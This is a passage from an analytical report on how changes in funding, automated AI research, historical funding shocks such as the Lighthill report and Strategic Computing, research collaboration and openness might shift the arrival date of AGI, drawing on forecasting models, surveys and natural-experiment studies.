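The table below applies both approaches to permanent changes in funding for the whole field. In the middle column, compute changes by the same percentage as funding, then resumes growing about 3.3-fold a year. The right-hand column is for a milestone that would otherwise arrive in five years. There, the speed of progress changes in line with the survey's elasticity of 0.74 and stays at its new level.

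| Change in funding | Compute keeps its growth rate | Survey elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 2% more | 6 days sooner | 4 weeks sooner |
| 5% more | 15 days sooner | 2 months sooner |
| Twice as much | 7 months sooner | 2 years sooner |
| Half as much | 7 months later | 3 years 4 months later |
| 90% less | 23 months later | 22 years later |

For small changes, the middle column is more believable because it accounts for how fast budgets are growing. By that estimate, a 2 to 5% rise in funding would bring AGI roughly one to two weeks closer. The result depends on the growth rate. Compute at OpenAI has grown faster than in the field as a whole, so a doubling there would save six months. If the field's compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for chip sales since 2024, a doubling would save nine months.

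Those weeks would cost about $14 billion to $37 billion, which is two to five per cent of the four largest companies' planned capital expenditure for 2026. A $10 billion grant would bring a milestone forward by about four days. Even this assumes that the donor renews the grant every year, that it grows along with everyone else's budget, and that it displaces no other funding. A donor who funds research that the large companies neglect might achieve more, but neither column measures that.

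The seven-month delay from a halving is a minimum for a real crash, because it assumes that growth resumes immediately, which is unlikely when investors have just lost most of their money. If annual spending on compute stayed flat instead, developers would still get more computation for the same money as hardware improved. In its 2016 question, AI Impacts said that the cost of computing had fallen 20-fold in ten years, or 35% more computation per dollar each year. If hardware kept improving at that rate, compute would grow about a quarter as fast as it does now (ln 1.35 / ln 3.3). In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, progress would eventually slow to a quarter of its old speed too, and a milestone three years away could take up to 12.

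The slowdown would come after a delay. Chips that developers have already bought would keep working, and algorithms would keep improving for a while because existing experiments would continue. A developer short of money could also cut experiments to protect funding for its next model, but its algorithms would be worse later.

Other effects would make a crash worse. Slower progress would hold back the revenue that helps pay for the next round of training. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the companies' budgets depend largely on investors' expectations rather than current revenue. Budgets could therefore fall quickly if investors became pessimistic, even if the models were still improving and customers were still paying.

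So far the losses have been much smaller. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers had cancelled projects worth $85 billion over three years. The $85 billion is about 12% of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. Even if nobody had built replacements elsewhere, a 12% loss of compute would cause a delay of about five or six weeks.

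### When AI systems do the research

Every estimate so far assumes that research inputs grow only when someone pays for more of them. The main exception is AI that does AI research. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says this could speed up progress, while technical limits or energy shortages could slow it despite large investments. If each new model adds to the research effort, some of the growth in that effort comes from earlier progress instead of new money.

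Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by making experimental compute the only research input. In particular, their forecast leaves out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. The condition that Cunningham and colleagues give for acceleration without growing outside inputs is

r × u × 6.5 > 1

- r is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. They set it to 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
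- u is the proportional increase in research effort for each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- 6.5 is how much the index rises when algorithmic quality goes up by a factor of e, or about 2.7. They infer it from how scores rise with training compute.

The condition holds when u is above 1/6.5, which gives their threshold of about 15% per point. If algorithms triple in quality, the index rises by 6.5 × ln 3, or about seven points. Because ideas get harder to find, the next tripling in quality will take longer than the last unless research effort also triples. If each point adds about 15% to research effort, seven points are enough to triple it without extra spending on research inputs.

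Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each one-point rise in the index makes engineers 9% more productive. They assume that AI made no difference to productivity in February 2025, and rely on a claim by Anthropic staff in 2026 that Claude, the company's AI model, had made them four times as productive. The index rose by 16 points in between, and the 16th root of 4 is 1.09. At that rate, tripling algorithmic quality raises research effort about 1.9-fold, so funders have to supply the remaining factor of 1.6 to keep algorithms improving at the same pace. Without the productivity gain from AI, they would have to supply the full factor of three.

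Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold claim is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. Even at the top of that range, AI's contribution falls to a factor of 1.4 and the funders' contribution rises to 2.2. These gains are in people's productivity, and research effort probably rises by less because it also depends on experiments.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. If that figure is right and research effort still triples each year, r is 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold drops to about 7% per point. The 9% estimate would then exceed the threshold, and AI progress would already be able to sustain its own acceleration. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower r and raise the threshold again.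 In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration a very loose first draft. They see several possible bottlenecks but no overwhelming evidence for any of them, so they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

Automated researchers need funding too, because they run on chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A developer whose budget stopped growing could run more agents only by taking compute from its experiments or its customers.

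Better algorithms may also be of little use without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for pretraining have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. They illustrate what this could mean with an extreme example, in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

Here A is algorithmic quality and T is training compute. As long as A is below T, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A reaches T, no number of automated researchers can raise capability further until the developer gets more training compute. A real limit would be less abrupt, and it might not exist. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they were building ever larger models, and they might look for other kinds of algorithms if compute stopped growing.

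If AI research did start to accelerate by itself, funding would matter more before that point than after it. Money spent beforehand could bring forward the acceleration and everything that followed from it, so a few months gained early might matter more than the table shows. A later slowdown in funding would have less effect, because the acceleration would no longer depend on growing budgets. Someone who wanted to delay AGI by limiting investment would have to act before the acceleration began, or reduce the compute that developers already had.

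In August 2025, METR published a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute on the chance of a large acceleration in AI progress. Eight people with experience in AI or in forecasting it, and ten "superforecasters" with strong records on general forecasting questions, estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the AI experts and 8% among the superforecasters. Both groups thought that physical compute was unlikely to speed up much and that improvements made after a model's main training run were the most likely to. They therefore mostly expected any acceleration to come from better methods rather than from a surge in spending on chips.

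METR also asked how their forecasts would change if AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, to 20.5%. The experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not only if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers altogether, and some superforecasters doubted it even then. METR calls these results only suggestive, because the sample was small and some participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

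## What happened when AI funding was cut or greatly increased?

Governments and companies have sharply cut or raised AI funding several times since the 1960s, which gives a rough check on the forecasts and surveys. But sponsors, like today's investors, tended to give more when research was producing results, so progress in a poorly funded decade might have been slow even with more money.

### Britain after the Lighthill report

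In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council, which published his report in 1973. Lighthill had no expertise in AI and spent 39 working days on the review. He saw value in factory automation and in using computers to study the brain, but was far more dismissive of "pure" AI research (Royal Society, *brain boxes*, 2025).

One of his objections was that in some areas, such as programs that prove theorems, a "combinatorial explosion" of possibilities cancelled out the gains from faster computers. If a program has ten options at every step, for example, a computer ten times as fast lets it look only one step further ahead. If he was right, spending more on computers would achieve very little in those areas.

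The council may have wanted a negative verdict. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) found that the council had steered an apparently independent report. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (an "AI winter" is a period when funding and interest collapse). He writes in *Communications of the ACM* that the council commissioned the review specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important centre for AI in Britain.

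After the Lighthill report, AI research continued at only a few British universities, including Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex. Large-scale support returned in the mid-1980s with the Alvey Programme, a £350 million government scheme for information technology that included AI. It is hard to say how much progress Britain lost in between. Lighthill claimed in 1982 that the changes after his report had greatly helped AI flourish at Edinburgh, but he was defending his own work. That same year, Roger Needham and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer reviewed British AI research and recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

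### DARPA's new priorities in the 1970s

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, paid for most American AI research from the 1960s to the 1990s. At first it attached few conditions. For example, one MIT project spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI with few specific objectives, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct and apparent military use. Lawmakers were worried about the military's influence on universities during the Vietnam War rather than about AI's results, so the amendment is close to a natural experiment. But it mainly changed what DARPA could fund. The National Research Council found that funding for the three leading laboratories, at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, did not "even diminish much".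 DARPA did demand more interim reports and more tangible results. After Lighthill's report and a similar American review, DARPA also moved money out of robotics. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which had committed heavily to robots.

Meanwhile the field kept growing. Haigh found that membership of the main American society for AI researchers and enthusiasts rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, or about 23% a year, up from about 19% a year over the previous four years. Membership measures interest rather than progress, but this growth is hard to reconcile with a general collapse. Haigh suggests that the people who later wrote the memoirs came from the few laboratories that felt the slowdown most.

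DARPA did end one large programme, which aimed to build computers that could understand continuous speech. In 1971 it committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund five more. Its advisers lowered the target vocabulary from 10,000 words to 1,000. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system came closest to the goals and may have exceeded them. But DARPA had not settled the test details in advance, and some of its managers thought the programme had failed. It did not fund the second five years, and it returned to large-scale work on speech recognition only in 1984.

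The eight-year funding gap probably delayed usable products by much less than eight years. IBM continued its own research and in 1975 hired James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical method at Carnegie Mellon during the DARPA programme. At IBM, their program took roughly an hour to decode one spoken sentence. The Bakers later founded Dragon Systems, which won DARPA contracts from 1986 and released dictation software with a 23,000-word vocabulary in 1997, once desktop computers were fast enough. More grants in the late 1970s might have improved the methods but would not have made computers cheap.

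### Japan's Fifth Generation project and the American response

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that used many processors at once and reasoned by formal logic. It also aimed to let people communicate with computers in ordinary language. The project contributed to research on programming languages but failed commercially.

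It had a larger effect on budgets abroad. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor, warned Americans that Japan would overtake them in computing unless their government invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers write down after interviewing specialists. Feigenbaum had co-founded three companies in the business, so he was not a neutral adviser. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, also by Haigh and published in *Communications of the ACM*, calls his campaign hugely successful.

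DARPA announced its Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and committed $1 billion to it over ten years. It wanted an assistant for fighter pilots, a self-driving land vehicle for the Army and a battle management system for the Navy. Federal funding for AI research rose steeply, as these figures from the National Research Council show, in millions of dollars:

| Type of research | 1984 | 1986 | 1988 |
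|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 44 | 82 | 86 |
| Applied | 62 | 171 | 188 |
| Total | 106 | 252 | 274 |

This increase is useful evidence because fear of Japan caused much of it, although early commercial successes also helped. Total funding grew 2.6-fold in four years, before adjusting for inflation. The AI Impacts survey implies an elasticity of 0.74, so this growth should have roughly doubled the speed of progress. Nobody measured general AI capability in the 1980s well enough to test this, but Haigh describes good progress in speech recognition and disappointment in the programme's other projects. DARPA abandoned the self-driving vehicle at the end of 1987, though work it had supported at Carnegie Mellon became an important foundation for later self-driving vehicles.

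Expert systems' rules were expensive to keep up to date, whereas DARPA had assumed that existing methods were ready for large-scale use and mainly needed better hardware. The computer maker DEC said that its best-known expert system and a related one saved more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems, which few companies could afford. A more ambitious project, Cyc, aimed to write down enough everyday knowledge for a computer to learn the rest by reading. Haigh reports that it received more than $500 million and 400 researchers from an industrial consortium, but it never achieved that goal.

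DARPA redirected its computing research towards high-performance machines for numerical work, and investors stopped backing AI start-ups, partly because the results had been disappointing. The Reagan administration's budget cuts also contributed, as did cheaper general-purpose workstations, which had destroyed the market for specialised AI computers.

Attendance at AI conferences fell from its 1986 peak until about 1999. Yet the number of AI-related patents awarded each year in the United States rose from roughly 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996. Some of that rise came from changes in the patent rules, and some of the patents presumably resulted from research funded before the cuts. Still, companies were clearly putting AI methods into products the whole time AI was out of fashion.

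The funding also had benefits besides progress towards AGI. A former head of DARPA reportedly said that one AI system, which the military used to plan the movement of troops and supplies in the 1990–91 Gulf War, had justified the agency's entire investment in AI.

### How neural networks survived

Most AI funding in the 1980s went to symbolic AI, in which programmers write down facts and rules for a computer to reason with. Neural networks, the basis of today's leading AI models, instead learn from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. They had once been well supported, and in the late 1950s the US military paid for the Mark I Perceptron, an early neural network that recognised images. But in 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer of adjustable connections could recognise only a limited range of patterns, and the leading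 AI laboratories lost interest. A widely used 1983 textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences.

Other researchers kept working on neural networks, often in psychology and engineering departments. Haigh's *Between the Booms*, in *Communications of the ACM*, describes this history. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train networks with several layers by working backwards from the errors in a network's output to correct each connection. Bell Labs used neural networks to read handwritten digits, and by 1996 its technology was in commercial machines for processing cheques. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students took a few months to match a speech recognition system that Microsoft had been developing for more than a decade. In 2012 Hinton and two students built AlexNet, which easily beat every other entry in a major image recognition competition.

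So small groups made the advances behind the present boom, while far more money had gone to methods that proved less useful. It clearly mattered which methods were funded. But the small groups also relied on other people's spending for cheap computers and large datasets. The inexpensive machines that replaced expert systems gave neural network researchers the computing power they had lacked, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Turbulent Past and Uncertain Future of Artificial Intelligence*. AlexNet ran on graphics chips, which were a cheap source of parallel computing.

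More money for neural networks could therefore have brought these advances forward. If the cost of computing had always fallen 20-fold per decade, the rate AI Impacts gave for the ten years before 2016, a group with ten times the budget could have afforded any given training run almost eight years earlier (10 × ln 10 / ln 20). The actual gain would probably have been smaller, since data was scarce before the web. In the 1970s and 1980s, IBM trained its speech systems partly on 100 million words of legal documents, which it had in digital form only because it was fighting antitrust cases.

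### The boom since 2022

Funding again followed success in the 2010s, when AlexNet and similar results set off a new wave of investment. Investment grew much more after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The four largest companies' planned capital expenditure for 2026 is about 7,000 times the $100 million a year that DARPA planned for Strategic Computing in the 1980s, before adjusting for inflation.

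This time there is more reason to think that money also changes the pace. Whitfill and colleagues found that extra compute lengthens time horizons fairly predictably, even when the algorithms stay the same. Developers can use relationships like this to estimate what a larger training run will achieve before they pay for it. DARPA had no comparable way to predict the returns on expert systems, and making one more capable meant paying people to write and maintain more rules.

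The 1980s are therefore a poor guide to what another doubling of compute would do for current models. They are more relevant to abilities that current methods might not produce at any scale. Strategic Computing's managers also believed they had the right methods and needed better hardware, and good results on narrow tasks had encouraged them.

### Has the boom drawn researchers away from other methods?

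Some researchers think that in the current boom, the field is again backing one approach too heavily. In 2024 François Chollet complained that large language models (LLMs), neural networks that developers first train to predict text, had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He called them an off-ramp on the path to AGI. He thought progress was faster around 2015, when far fewer people worked on AI but they explored more directions. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has also complained that basic research is hard to fund.

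Researchers follow funding. Peter Hart helped create a famous search algorithm while working on robots at the Stanford Research Institute. When DARPA stopped funding the robot project, he moved to expert systems, and in 1983 he co-founded a company to sell services based on them. After the expert systems boom ended, the field became more varied. Researchers who had lost faith in the dominant methods tried new ones, and about a dozen specialised conferences took over from the two main general ones.

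One reply is that LLMs deserve the attention. Chollet's claim about the pace looks weak on METR's measure, because time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before. But METR's tasks are mostly software work, which suits LLMs, so this doesn't settle whether progress towards AGI has sped up. LLM developers also use ideas from other research traditions, such as reinforcement learning, the field Sutton is known for, which is now central to training models that reason.

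Recent results don't reliably predict which method will succeed in the long run. A funder who followed them in 1983 would have backed expert systems and given nothing to neural networks. But most neglected ideas never become as successful as neural networks did. In the 1990s many researchers were excited about artificial life, which simulates evolving populations of programs, but the field declined. Spreading money more widely would have supported both neural networks and artificial life.

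The effect on other approaches depends largely on whether they have lost researchers and money in absolute terms or only as a share of the total. If AI funding rises tenfold while their share falls from 50% to 5%, they receive as much as before. They could still lose people, because LLM developers can outbid universities for a limited supply of researchers. Chollet and Sutton's complaints are evidence that some researchers feel crowded out, but they don't show how many have left other approaches or whether those people would have found anything.

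Funding alternative approaches need not cost much. About $720 million would be 0.1% of the four companies' planned capital expenditure for 2026, and more than two and a half times the federal AI research budget of 1988, without adjusting for inflation. That could support many groups as small as Hinton's. It would not pay for a full test of an idea that works only at the scale of today's largest models, so researchers with such an idea might still need to persuade a frontier developer to try it.

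## Do researchers make faster progress when they work together?

Three people built AlexNet, but average team size has risen steadily across scientific fields, and co-authors now routinely work in different institutions and countries, as Huang and Xie (2026) note in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*. This trend doesn't show that joint work is faster, because researchers have other reasons to collaborate, such as lengthening their publication lists.

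### How joint work helps and what it costs

Co-authors can divide the labour. One person prepares the training data while another writes the code, and each gets quicker with practice. Each can also contribute knowledge that the others lack. As a field grows, newcomers must study longer to reach its frontier, so they specialise more narrowly and need more partners to cover a whole problem. Some researchers also need a partner's equipment, such as a company's chips.

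Researchers who coordinate can also avoid repeating each other's work. Suppose 20 groups each pick one of 20 equally promising ideas at random. On average, they will try about 13 of the ideas, because some groups will pick the same one. If they agree beforehand who tries what, they can cover all 20.

The drawbacks of collaboration grow with the team. Five people form 10 pairs who may need to keep each other informed, and 50 people form 1,225. Decisions also take longer when more people have to agree. The sociologist John Walsh told The Conversation that people in small teams are more likely to take chances because less money and fewer careers are at stake.

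People who work together may also settle on the same idea. If five independent groups each have a 10% chance of choosing the right approach, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them does. If they merge and agree on a single plan, better information might double their chance of being right, but only to 20%. A merged team would carry out its plan faster, which helps only if the plan is good.

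In the ideas production function, collaboration could give progress a one-time boost or raise its long-run pace. Making every research hour 10% more productive has the same effect as adding 10% more research input, so it brings milestones forward once. But λ, the elasticity of new ideas with respect to research input, is below 1 partly because duplication gets worse as a field grows. If better coordination kept duplication from getting worse, λ would rise, and the long-run pace of algorithmic progress would rise in proportion. Studies of collaboration mostly count papers and citations over a few years, so they can't distinguish between the two effects.

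### When the First World War cut scientists off

In 1914, World War I split the scientific world into an Allied camp and a Central camp led by Germany. Foreign journals arrived late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or held them for one side only. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their Central colleagues. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) uses this break to study how much scientists depend on research from abroad.

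The break was visible in the citations of 160 leading journals, where the share going to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to research from home. Citations to enemy research from before the war did not fall in this way, so scientists probably failed to cite the new work because they were unaware of it, not out of hostility.

Iaria and colleagues then followed 8,734 university scientists from 1905 to 1930. Some worked in fields that had relied heavily on the other camp's frontier research, and others in fields that had relied on research from home. Before the war, 32% of American biochemists' citations to frontier research went to the future enemy camp, mostly to Germany, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914, the number of papers the biochemists published each year fell by about a third relative to scientists in fields like American biology. Italian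 physicists had relied on the other camp unusually heavily, and their output fell by an estimated 55% relative to a field whose citations to frontier research had all been to work from home.

Losing access to the best research reduced scientists' output most. Losing the top 1% of papers, by later citations, reduced output about twice as much as losing the top 3%. Scientists who had relied on the other camp's frontier research also produced less Nobel-nominated work and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. Their relative output had not recovered by 1930.

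War disrupts research in many other ways, but the result held in most of the obvious checks. Iaria and colleagues still found it when they compared scientists only with others in the same field, camp and year, when they left out chemists (many of whom had worked on weapons), and when they accounted for each country's war deaths.

The study also bears on convergence, since the two camps' research grew less alike after 1914, judging by the titles of their papers. The scientists who lost the most contact did worse, although they might have gained if exploring their own directions had been valuable enough. But the study compares scientists who lost more contact with scientists who lost less, so it can't show whether the extra variety helped science as a whole. A benefit that everyone shared would not appear in that comparison.

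The study's main limitation here is that most of these scientists lost access to research rather than collaborators. It is therefore good evidence that access to frontier research matters, but weaker evidence about co-authorship. A modern researcher who loses a foreign co-author can usually still read that person's papers the day they appear.

### When Chinese researchers lost American partners

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to stop economic espionage and ended it in early 2022. In practice it complicated the paperwork for joint US–Chinese research, made funding harder to get and led American institutions to exclude some researchers. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) treats the initiative and other American restrictions from 2018 as a natural experiment.

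They compared 23,662 Chinese researchers who had worked closely with Americans, but not with Europeans, and 17,858 who had worked closely with Europeans but not with Americans. They chose both groups from publications between 2008 and 2012 and followed them from 2013 to 2021. If the two groups would otherwise have developed alike, any gap that opened after 2018 is an effect of the restrictions. For the researchers with American partners, the estimates were:

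| Yearly outcome | Change relative to the pre-2018 average |
|---|---|
| Papers | about 1% fewer |
| Citations | about 6% fewer |
| Papers in the top 5% of journals | about 9% fewer |

Researchers who stopped working with their American co-authors published nearly as much, but their work was less successful. They quickly replaced them with people from other countries who had weaker citation records.

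Aghion and colleagues found that when Chinese researchers lost American co-authors, their loss of papers in top journals was about four times as large as the Americans' share of the authorship would suggest. If one of a paper's four authors is American, for example, that share is a quarter, and four times that is the whole paper. The loss was therefore roughly what one would see if every American had been essential to every paper.

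The partner's role mattered too. In many laboratory sciences, the last author is the senior scientist who provides guidance and resources, while middle authors usually play supporting roles. Chinese researchers who had relied on American last authors published 23% fewer papers in top journals, while those who had relied on middle authors lost very little. This suggests that the partners were valuable more for their judgement, laboratories or money than for their labour. The finding is hard to apply to AI, though, because Aghion and colleagues left out computer science, where authors are often listed alphabetically.

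The loss for China as a whole is much less certain. The researchers in the study account for a fall of only about 1% in the country's papers in top journals. Aghion and colleagues extended their results to every Chinese researcher who had lost American partners and estimated a loss of about 4% of all China's papers and 20% of those in top journals. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it assumes that less dependent researchers lost as much per partner as more dependent ones. China's output in top journals kept growing throughout.

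The finding is also uncertain because the two groups' trends before 2018 match only after statistical adjustment, and Aghion and colleagues cite a similarly designed study that found a considerably smaller effect. The restrictions also reduced funding for joint projects, so part of the loss may be due to having less money rather than to working with fewer collaborators.

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) examines the broader effects of US–China tensions. It found that ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and that the productivity of ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States fell by 8 to 11%. Researchers worried about an investigation may work less well even if all their co-authors stay.

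### Do small teams make the breakthroughs?

Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) studied more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014 in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. Large teams tended to develop recent, popular ideas, while small teams drew on older, less popular ones and more often sent research in a new direction. This pattern would be expected if working together makes researchers converge. In UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, Evans advised funders to act like venture capitalists and back many small, largely disconnected efforts.

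The finding depends on how one measures disruption. Wu and colleagues used an index that counts later papers:

D = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

- F is the number of later papers that cite the paper in question but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper.

The idea is that if a paper changes its field, later researchers will cite it and stop citing earlier work. A paper with F = 60, B = 20 and R = 20 scores 0.4.

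The score's weakness is that it depends on how many references the paper has. If the same paper had a longer reference list, some of the 60 would probably also cite one of the added references, and many other papers would cite those references but not the paper. With F = 50, B = 30 and R = 120, the score would fall to 0.1, even though the paper's contribution was the same. Larger teams cite more references, which lowers their scores.

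Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) adjusted for changes in citation practice in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* and found that disruption rose slightly with team size. The difference between teams of 2 and 25 was 0.09 standard deviations, which they consider noise.

Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, defended the original result. They argued that Petersen and colleagues had counted only the first five years of citations, while small teams' best work often takes a decade or more to gain recognition. They also found that larger teams scored higher on the index with five years of citations, but smaller teams scored higher with ten or more. For example, among 676,831 papers from 2005, large teams scored higher after five years and small teams scored higher after twenty.

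Huang and Xie challenge this defence in a preprint. They randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors, then recalculated the index. After this change, disruption rose with team size for every citation period they tried, from two years to thirty. They also designed a new score, which applies the formula to one reference at a time and averages the results. It rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

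To test the new score, they checked whether it ranked prize-winning and other celebrated papers above ordinary ones. In six collections it did so 94 to 98% of the time, compared with 26 to 79% for the old index. This is less decisive than it looks, because the new score also tends to rise with the number of citations. Suppose a paper cites a reference that 1,000 other papers also cite. If the paper has 10 citations, all from papers that don't cite that reference, it scores 10/1,010, or about 0.01. With 1,000 such citations it would score 0.5. Celebrated papers have many citations, and larger teams' papers tend to have more than average, so both could score well without being especially disruptive.

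The original claim about papers is therefore in serious doubt, but the opposite claim isn't secure either. Huang and Xie did not examine patents or software. The value of trying different approaches is a better argument for funding many small AI groups than this index is.

### Why joint papers would look better anyway

Papers by larger teams get more citations on average, but able researchers also attract more partners, so this gap could exist even if collaboration had no effect. Suppose that able researchers' papers get 30 citations each and other researchers' papers get 10, with or without co-authors. If both groups write the same number of papers, but able researchers write three-quarters of theirs jointly and the others write one-quarter of theirs jointly, joint papers will average 25 citations and solo papers 15.

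Aghion and colleagues found the same kind of sorting in their data. Chinese researchers who worked closely with both Americans and Europeans had published more and had better citation records than the researchers in the study, while those who worked closely with neither had weaker records. Foreign partners may have helped them, but successful researchers also find it easier to get foreign partners, so Aghion and colleagues compared two groups who both had foreign partners instead of comparing joint papers with domestic ones.

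Huang and Xie found that Nobel Prize-winning papers had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same fields and decades. This doesn't necessarily mean that larger teams do better research, because a scientist good enough to win may also have been good enough to run a large laboratory.

Citations can also rise for reasons unrelated to quality. A paper with more authors has more people to present it and to cite it later. Researchers also tend to cite work from their own country, so a joint US–Chinese paper can benefit from this tendency in both countries.

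Collaboration can improve each paper without speeding up research, because four people who write one paper together might have written several separately. The joint paper has to be better by enough to make up for the ones they didn't write. Progress per researcher therefore matters more to the date of AGI than citations per paper. Iaria and colleagues allowed for this by dividing each paper among its authors.

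### Joint papers in AI

Most evidence about collaboration in AI measures how often it happens. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than those of any other pair of countries, and that China overtook the United Kingdom as the United States' largest partner in 2017. But Chinese researchers wrote more than 70% of their AI papers without foreign partners, and less than 12% with Americans, according to *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023).

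Collaboration between the United States and China in critical technologies peaked in 2019, according to *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian think tank ASPI, though the United States remains China's largest research partner. In machine learning, the share of papers with authors from more than one country fell between 2020 and 2024. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) links this to fewer joint US–Chinese papers. It also cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the number of joint US–Chinese AI papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021 but grew by only 2.1% in 2021.

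AI capabilities kept improving over the same period, and by METR's measure they have improved faster since 2024 than before. Rapid progress therefore didn't require growth in cross-border co-authorship, though more co-authorship might have made it even faster.

Collaboration between companies and universities seems more promising, because companies have chips and engineers, while universities have specialists in many subjects and more freedom to pursue unfashionable ideas. American researchers wrote the most joint academic and corporate AI papers between 2015 and 2019, more than twice as many as those in the European Union, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). These counts don't show whether collaboration sped up research. Selection is also a problem here, since companies choose the academics they work with and presumably choose good ones. A company could provide much better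 evidence by offering computing time to academics, choosing at random among applicants it considered equally good, and comparing the later work of those who received it with that of those who didn't.

### From papers to dates

These studies measure papers, citations, prizes or patents. None measures when a technology reached a given capability, so using them to estimate how collaboration affects the date of AGI requires an assumption about how those measures relate to progress in capability.

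One way to estimate the delay is to treat lost output as lost research effort in the model of Whitfill and colleagues. If a loss of contact permanently cut the whole field's research effort by 10%, about the size of the fall in top-journal papers among the Chinese researchers, algorithms would eventually be about 10% worse than otherwise, with λ/β at 0.95. If the field's compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, effective compute would grow about tenfold a year, making up the difference in about two weeks. A cut of one-third, as large as the American biochemists' loss, would take about two months to make up.

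The 2016 AI Impacts survey implies longer delays, as it did for funding cuts. Its elasticity for researcher effort is 0.51, so if a milestone is otherwise five years away, a 10% cut in effort would delay it by about three months and a one-third cut by a little over a year.

Both calculations could be badly wrong, because a count of papers is a poor measure of which ideas matter. The most productive researchers lost the most in both natural experiments, so a fall in the average may understate the damage. But the whole field is unlikely to lose its partners at once, and a drop in international co-authorship would leave frontier developers' own teams intact. The developers would lose more if the next important idea depended on an outside partnership that never formed.

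## Does publishing papers, code and models speed up AI development?

Researchers who never work together can still build on each other's results if they publish them. How much others can learn depends on what a developer releases. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024) treats data, code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) as separate things that a developer can release more or less openly. Someone with only the weights can run the model but can't tell how the developer trained it.

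Publishing could help followers catch up with the leading developer, or it could help the leader get further ahead. Catching up doesn't by itself bring the first AGI any sooner.

### Bostrom's argument

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought openness would speed up progress in the short run. One person's use of an algorithm doesn't stop anyone else from using it, so giving it away lets more people apply it at little cost. He expected the gain to be small because AI researchers already published so much.

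In the long run, openness also affects how much companies invest. Suppose an idea costs $50 million to develop and earns $10 million a month until rivals copy it. If rivals need eight months to work it out, the company earns $80 million and the research is profitable. If companies have to publish and rivals need only three months, it earns $30 million and the research loses money. But the company can also read its rivals' work. If that cuts its research costs to $25 million, the research is profitable again.

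Bostrom lists several reasons for companies to invest in research even if they don't keep it secret. Copying takes time, so the originator keeps a head start. Companies that do original research find it easier to keep up with other people's research. They can give software away and sell something that goes with it, such as technical support. Able researchers also prefer employers who let them publish, because publications build their reputations.

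He concludes that a general rule requiring openness could either speed up progress or slow it down. He thinks a single developer choosing to publish more of its basic research is more likely to speed it up, since other companies could still make most of their profits from secrecy. But he also cites an economic model in which free inventions crowd out enough commercial research to slow growth. He expects a bit more openness to have no more than a "modest influence" on the speed of AI development, and worries more that it would bring competitors closer together.

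### How quickly followers catch up

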